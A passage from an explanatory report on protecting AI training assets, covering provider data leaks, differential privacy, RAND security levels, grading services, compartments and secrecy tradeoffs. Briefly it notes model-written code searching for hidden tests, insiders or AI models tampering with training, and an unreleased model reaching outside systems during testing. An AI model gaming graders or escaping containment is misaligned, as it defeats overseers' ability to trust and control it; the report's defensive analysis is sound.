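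At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, defines this in *Zero Data Retention* as a provider not storing a customer's data for any period. Such a promise limits what a later intruder can find in storage, but it can't stop an attacker who is already inside from copying requests as they arrive.

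Some of the prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace for cheap access to models, sellers could turn on logging and read what customers sent. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to a server as its administrator. Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese developer's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Employees or others with access evidently kept some of the text. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

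After Dragos's report, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew its zero-retention label from 125 of the endpoints through which providers offer models, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter has not said whether these are the three breached providers, and the tests found no breach of OpenRouter itself. MiniMax then acknowledged that its security software had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, and opened some of those links. It said that it had checked some requests and found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties, and that it had turned off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed.

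The method detects only people who use the planted credentials. Someone who copied the prompts to train a model but ignored the credentials would not have been detected, so the number of breaches is a minimum. The experiment also does not show that anyone trained on the prompts. Its most direct lesson for a developer is that a supplier contract forbidding storage needs technical checks, and planted credentials are a cheap one. A developer could also put them in its own stored chat logs and training sets.

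### Redaction and differential privacy

Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists pseudonymisation and differential privacy among the protective measures in the EDPB's opinion. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. If D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, a training method M must satisfy the following for every set of outcomes S:

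P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. Suppose a model trained without the user's calendar would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing her chemotherapy entry. Ignoring δ, if ε is 1, including the calendar can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million. If ε is 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%, which is a much weaker guarantee.

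At each training step, the usual method calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit, adds the changes together, and adds random noise. If the limit is 0.1, a change of (+0.2, +0.1) to two weights shrinks to about (+0.09, +0.045). The limit keeps any single conversation from having a large effect, and the noise hides most of the effect that remains.

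The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each record is one conversation and a user mentions her treatment in ten, ε effectively rises from 1 to 10, and the limit in the example rises from 2.7 in a million to about 2.2%. Protecting all of a user's conversations together requires more noise or a smaller contribution from each user. The noise also makes the model worse. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-weight model that Google released in 2025, had an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as models trained without such noise five years earlier.

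Differential privacy also doesn't protect the training file itself, so a thief who copies the chat logs can still read the calendar entry. Redaction, which removes sensitive details from the text, protects both the file and the model, but it misses some of them. If a filter catches 99% of the 5 million names and numbers in a dataset, 50,000 remain. A few missed credentials let the attacker get from Cursor's traces into its other systems. Text without a name can also identify someone, for example by mentioning a rare illness and a small town.

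Redaction can also ruin an example. If the filter replaces every date with a blank, the calendar conversation no longer shows that the program skips 29 February. The developer could keep the date and replace the rest of the entry with an invented one, such as "29 February, 9:00, piano lesson". The model could still learn from the bug, and a thief would learn nothing about the user's health.

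## How strongly should each asset be protected?

Stronger protection costs money and slows research, so a developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. RAND's five security levels, developed for model weights, help with that decision because each corresponds to a class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same levels and add measures for protecting training methods, or insights. The table shows the attackers and some of the added measures.

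| Level | Attackers to stop | Budget per operation | Some measures added for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of laptops and servers |
| 2 | A professional hacker working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing, access by role, disk encryption |
| 3 | Ten professionals working for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Formal data classification, named compartments, an insider-threat programme |
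| 4 | 100 specialists working for a year with a state's help | Up to $10 million | Networks with no outside connection, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists working for years for a leading cyber power | Up to $1 billion | Isolated, hardened facilities, no remote work |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND expects levels 1 to 4 to stop most of the attackers in their row, but says only that a level 5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to do so. A developer can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for training methods.

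The main protection added for insights is the compartment, a set of files that only certain people may open. At level 2, a manager would share the calendar task's hidden tests with the engineers who need them. At level 3, the tests would belong to a compartment with a codeword and a list of authorised people. The access system would enforce the list and log any movement of files to other compartments. At level 4, the compartment would have its own encryption keys, so someone who stole another compartment's keys could not open it. At level 5, people who work in one of the most sensitive compartments would not work in any other.

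The experts RAND consulted thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these routes depend on the defender's mistakes. Some of the leaks described earlier fit this pattern. For example, restricting access by role, a level 2 measure, would have kept strangers out of Scale AI's project manuals. The experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most of those with an intelligence background considered them essential.

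### What developers promise

The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly level 3. This is an outsider's judgement of each company as a whole, and a company may protect its datasets less well than its weights. The essay also describes how, in April 2026, unauthorised people used a contractor's access to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. It suggests that companies list their valuable assets, including training data, and decide which need extra security.

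OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, makes the clearest promise about data. It names training data, customer data and model weights as critical assets, and commits OpenAI to protecting all three from unauthorised access. The list does not include RL environments, though they might count as training data. For unreleased weights, OpenAI also promises specific measures, such as encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person.

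OpenAI has a second policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which is based on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. It requires safeguards during development, not just at release, once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this policy because its models were approaching or reaching such thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

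Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses theft mainly in terms of weights. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly RAND's level 4 once models can replace scarce weapons experts or large teams of researchers, but Anthropic does not commit to doing so unilaterally. A non-binding Anthropic plan from October 2024 went somewhat further on other assets, proposing to classify data, restrict access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" by role, and monitor access to "high value IP" as well as weights.

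Anthropic's more recent goals concern tampering more than data theft. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims by July 2027 to harden its systems against attempts to compromise weights and model training. It also wants central records of all critical development work by January 2027, which AI would search for signs that insiders, attackers or AI models had manipulated training. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a possible project to identify and better protect its most valuable algorithmic secrets, but Anthropic chose two other projects instead.

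Anthropic has also tried checking a sample of its post-training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. It no longer does this routinely, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. But the check looked for serious conflicts that Claude could detect, so it might not have caught a small dishonest change to a grader.

### A proposed classification

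RAND does not assign security levels to particular assets, but a developer can compare RAND's attack budgets with a thief's likely gain. By the earlier estimates, 5,000 stolen RL tasks would be worth about $1.5 million to $3.9 million to a rival, and a batch of preference comparisons would be worth $2.9 million at most. An attack costing less than $1 million would clearly be profitable, but level 3 defences should stop most attacks of that size. A thief would then need a larger operation, costing up to $10 million, which might not be profitable.

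This comparison is weak in places because RAND's budgets leave out tools that the attackers already have, one operation can capture several assets, and a government may want data for reasons other than profit. The table is therefore a reasoned proposal, not an established standard. Each number in brackets is the level that the consideration would justify by itself.

| Asset | Ease of copying | Rival's gain | Harm from tampering | Legal duty | Suggested level |
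|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web corpus | Hard | Low (1) | Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) | 2 |
| Curation recipe | Very easy | High (3) | Moderate (2) | Low (1) | 3 |
| Licensed works | Moderate | Low to high (1–3) | Low (1) | High (3) | 3 |
| User data | Easy | Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) | High (3–4) | 3 for live logs, 4 for archives |
| Preference data | Very easy | Moderate (2), or high if recent and expert (3) | Moderate (2) | Low (1) without raters' details | 2 or 3 |
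| Reward model | Moderate | Moderate (2) | High (3) | Low (1) | 3, or higher if built from a better-protected model |
| RL environments | Easy, except for container images | High (3) | High (3) | Low (1) without private code or records | 3 |
| Graders and hidden tests | Very easy | High (3), or very high for a whole collection (4) | High (3) | Low (1) | 3 for each compartment, 4 for a whole collection |

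The suggested level for each asset is the highest number in its row, because an average would let a low commercial value cancel out a legal duty. For example, a vendor's old passport scans are worthless to a rival but need level 3 because criminal gangs can exploit them. The law does not refer to RAND's levels. Ease of copying has no number because it mainly affects which controls will work.

**Raw web corpus.** Level 2 is enough, despite the work of collecting the corpus, because a rival can download most of the same pages. A finished training mix should have the same level as the recipe, because it reveals much of the recipe and may include expensive synthetic text. Guarding the stored pages more strictly would not keep out pages that were already poisoned when the developer crawled them.

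**Curation recipe.** Level 4 seems too strict for a recipe, even though a recipe is tiny and remains useful for several generations of models. Competitors often find an equally good one within a year or two, so the advantage is fairly short. The engineers who use the recipe also remember much of it, so level 4 would restrict where they travel and work.

**Licensed works.** A rival might be able to license the same archive for a modest sum, which would suggest level 1 or 2. But if the rival stole it, the publisher could lose far more than the rival gained, and a licence that limits access to named staff and requires separate storage and audits already imposes much of level 3.

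**User data.** A foreign intelligence service might value millions of private conversations much more than a competing developer would, which is an argument for level 4. However, a chatbot has to receive messages over the internet, so its live logs cannot be kept on an isolated network. A developer can move the conversations it keeps for training or a lawsuit to an isolated network and delete the rest.

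**Preference data.** Old comparisons of ordinary chat answers need only level 2 protection, because public datasets and cheap AI judges are good substitutes. Recent judgements by doctors or lawyers need level 3, and so do the instructions for raters, which can reveal an upcoming product.

**Reward model.** The risk of tampering would justify level 3, because the developer trains its main model to score highly on the reward model. Theft alone would not, since a rival can build a reward model for general chat cheaply. However, developers often build a reward model by adjusting a pretrained language model. If they start with their best one, the reward model contains a slightly altered copy of that model's weights, which a thief might be able to turn back into a text generator.

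**Environments and graders.** Suppose a developer owns a million tasks that a rival could generate for $300 each. Fit and shelf life are 0.6 and 0.8, as before, and the rival has enough chips to exploit a third of the tasks. A rival that copied them all would gain 0.6 × 0.8 × 1/3 × $300 million, or $48 million. That would more than pay for a $10 million operation, so the whole collection needs level 4. If the developer divides it into 50 compartments, each is worth slightly less than $1 million to the rival, and level 3 should be enough.

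Some developers fine-tune models on hazardous material, such as biological data, to find out how dangerous a model could become. Whichever row such a dataset falls under, it deserves at least the protection level of the model it can produce, even if no competitor would pay for it.

### Limits on outbound traffic

In a 2025 report, Anthropic listed limits on outbound traffic among its measures for protecting weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the company enforces its limits at the network level, while RAND's level 4 requires hardware to enforce such limits. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a physical limit around the systems that hold weights, which would still work if other defences failed.

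Under such a limit, larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which the draft acknowledges might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. As the earlier transfer times show, a limit suits a pretraining corpus but does little to protect preference data or hidden tests.

A developer can protect small files with software that recognises what data is leaving its systems. At level 3, sensitive files carry labels, and the system blocks programs from copying them to unapproved places. At level 4, the operating system also labels anything derived from a sensitive file, such as an extract pasted into a new document. This can interrupt ordinary work, for example when an engineer wants to send a colleague an error message that quotes a test. Labelling also can't stop someone from photographing a screen or remembering a recipe.

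### Graders as a remote service

A developer can keep hidden tests on a separate grading service and never copy them into the environments. When a model finishes repairing a calendar program, for example, the training software sends the changed files to the service. The service runs the tests in a fresh container, returns a score and deletes the container. Engineers can then run thousands of environments without being able to read the tests, and someone who steals the environments does not get the tests.

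The extra step takes computing time. A training run with 5,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each needs 320,000 gradings. If each takes 30 seconds, they add up to about 2,700 hours of container time, though thousands of containers can share the work. The burden on researchers is probably a bigger problem. An engineer who sees only a score of 0 can't tell whether the repair or the test is faulty, so someone with access to the tests has to investigate. Faulty graders may therefore stay in use for longer.

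Scores also reveal information about the tests. If the service reports the share of tests passed, a user can change one date at a time and see which changes raise the score. Reporting only pass or fail and limiting the number of submissions makes this harder. More seriously, the service has to run code the model wrote, and that code could look for the tests while it runs. The service should therefore run the repaired program in one container and keep the expected answers in another. These measures don't protect copies kept by the vendor that wrote the tests.

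### Compartments for vendors

A developer can give each vendor only the material for its own project, under a codename that does not reveal the product. It can also have the vendor's staff work on the developer's machines instead of downloading files. Sherman recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier", which means checking that vendors and other partners have suitable security.

Dividing work among vendors reduces the chance of losing everything, but not necessarily the average loss. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a breach each year. If one vendor holds all the tasks, the developer has a 5% chance of losing them all. If ten vendors hold a tenth each, the chance of at least one breach rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but each breach exposes only a tenth of the tasks. The expected loss is 5% of the tasks either way. Dividing the work helps if each vendor then holds too little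 to be worth attacking, or if losing the whole collection would be more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it.

Vendors may do worse work if they know less about the task. The annotators in Liu and colleagues' experiment improved a reward model more when they had a guideline and notes on each task. A developer that keeps its guideline secret from vendors could lose much of what it is paying them for.

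Compartments also fail when something connects them. Ten vendors that all use LiteLLM could suffer the same attack on the same day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might reveal restricted material to unauthorized people. The assistant therefore needs the same permissions as the person using it.

### Marked copies

A marked copy, or canary trap, has small differences that identify who received it. The canary strings described earlier are the same in every copy, so they can't identify the recipient. If a guide for raters contains ten places where either of two phrases would work, the developer can make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, distinct versions. When one appears online, the developer can tell from its combination of phrases whose copy leaked. RAND introduces marked copies at level 4 and suggests that companies could also vary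 training recipes or parameter settings.

Rewording a phrase to mark a guide is harmless, but changing a setting in a recipe could spoil a colleague's experiment. Developers also have to track every version, and staff may resent documents designed to catch them. Marks work best for documents that might reach a journalist or a public website. They are much less useful against a rival that trains on the files without showing them to anyone. A thief can also find the marks by comparing two copies, or have a language model rewrite the text.

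### Timed deletion

Developers can give a copy an expiry date by encrypting it with its own key and keeping that key on a central server. When the server deletes the key, the copy becomes unreadable wherever it is. This is particularly useful for data that a vendor needs for only a few weeks. A 90-day limit would have removed most of the traces later stolen from Cursor, and any credentials in them, before the attacker arrived.

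After expiry, researchers can no longer repeat an old experiment exactly, and they have to ask for an extension when a project runs late. A company may also have to suspend deletion because of a lawsuit. Expiry does not affect text that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere, or what a model has learned from it.

### The case for protecting less

Publishing training data helps outsiders study it and find faults. Much of the best evidence about how data affects models comes from projects that published their data, such as Olmo 3. Because the datasets they studied were public, Huang and colleagues could trace benchmark questions that had leaked into training data, and Djuhera and colleagues could identify preference pairs that might have the wrong answer marked as better. Commercial datasets probably have similar faults, but independent researchers can't look for them. Publication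 also lets authors find their books in the data and gives more people a chance to notice poisoned documents.

Secrecy also makes developers repeat one another's work. If five companies each spend $10 million on similar collections of tasks, together they spend $50 million on something they could have shared for little more than $10 million. Universities and small companies, which can't afford to build such collections, may be unable to check the leading developers' results.

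Lost staff productivity may cost a developer even more. Suppose 500 researchers each cost $1 million a year, including their computing, and strict compartments make them 5% less productive. The developer would lose $25 million a year, more than six times what a rival would gain by stealing the 5,000 tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which the strictest compartments prevent. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It has since built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and plans to run some models in isolation soon.

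Tighter controls can also delay training, as happened at OpenAI. After an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test, the company restricted network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI was trying to contain a model rather than protect data from a rival, but similar restrictions to protect data would affect the same researchers.

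Finally, a fast developer may not need to keep its data secret for long, because preference data and RL tasks go out of date quickly. If secrecy delays the next dataset by a month, the delay could reduce the developer's advantage more than the theft of the last dataset would.

### The case for secrecy

The commercial argument for protection is that companies would build fewer expensive datasets if competitors could copy them immediately. If a developer paid experts $5 million for tasks, its rivals could train on them for only the cost of the computation, so each company would have a reason to wait for another to pay. Hidden tests also lose much of their value once they are public. A developer usually has no right to publish users' conversations or licensed books.

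The national-security argument is that stolen knowledge could help a country make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which rivalled American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation, partly because of better methods. They add that post-training methods are cheap enough for a small group to use on a public model, and that some of these methods might make weapons easier to develop. Theft could matter even more if AI takes over AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer's best models to become more valuable for internal research than for sale, which would give governments a strong reason to steal them or sabotage the work.

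This argument is much stronger for some assets than for others. A dataset that teaches a model to break into computer networks could be dangerous in itself, unlike a dataset of a thousand calendar repairs. The DeepSeek example also shows the limits of secrecy, because American companies could not have kept secret the methods that DeepSeek invented itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not take a side on which methods companies should share, a question they call highly contested.

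In an Atlantic Council paper, Sherman warns against a "one-size-fits-all" approach to AI data. He argues that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time, such as training data around 2017 and model weights more recently, and so neglect the others. Ordinary measures such as encryption and access controls already address many of the risks, but poisoned training data needs separate filtering. Countries that write rules with different kinds of data in mind may also create unintended barriers.

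A developer can be open about some assets and strict about others. It could publish its web filters, let auditors search licensed works in a locked room, and keep its graders secret while it uses them. The hardest choice may be whether to publish retired tasks. Publishing them would show outsiders exactly what the developer had rewarded its model for doing, but it would also give weaker rivals tasks at a useful level of difficulty.
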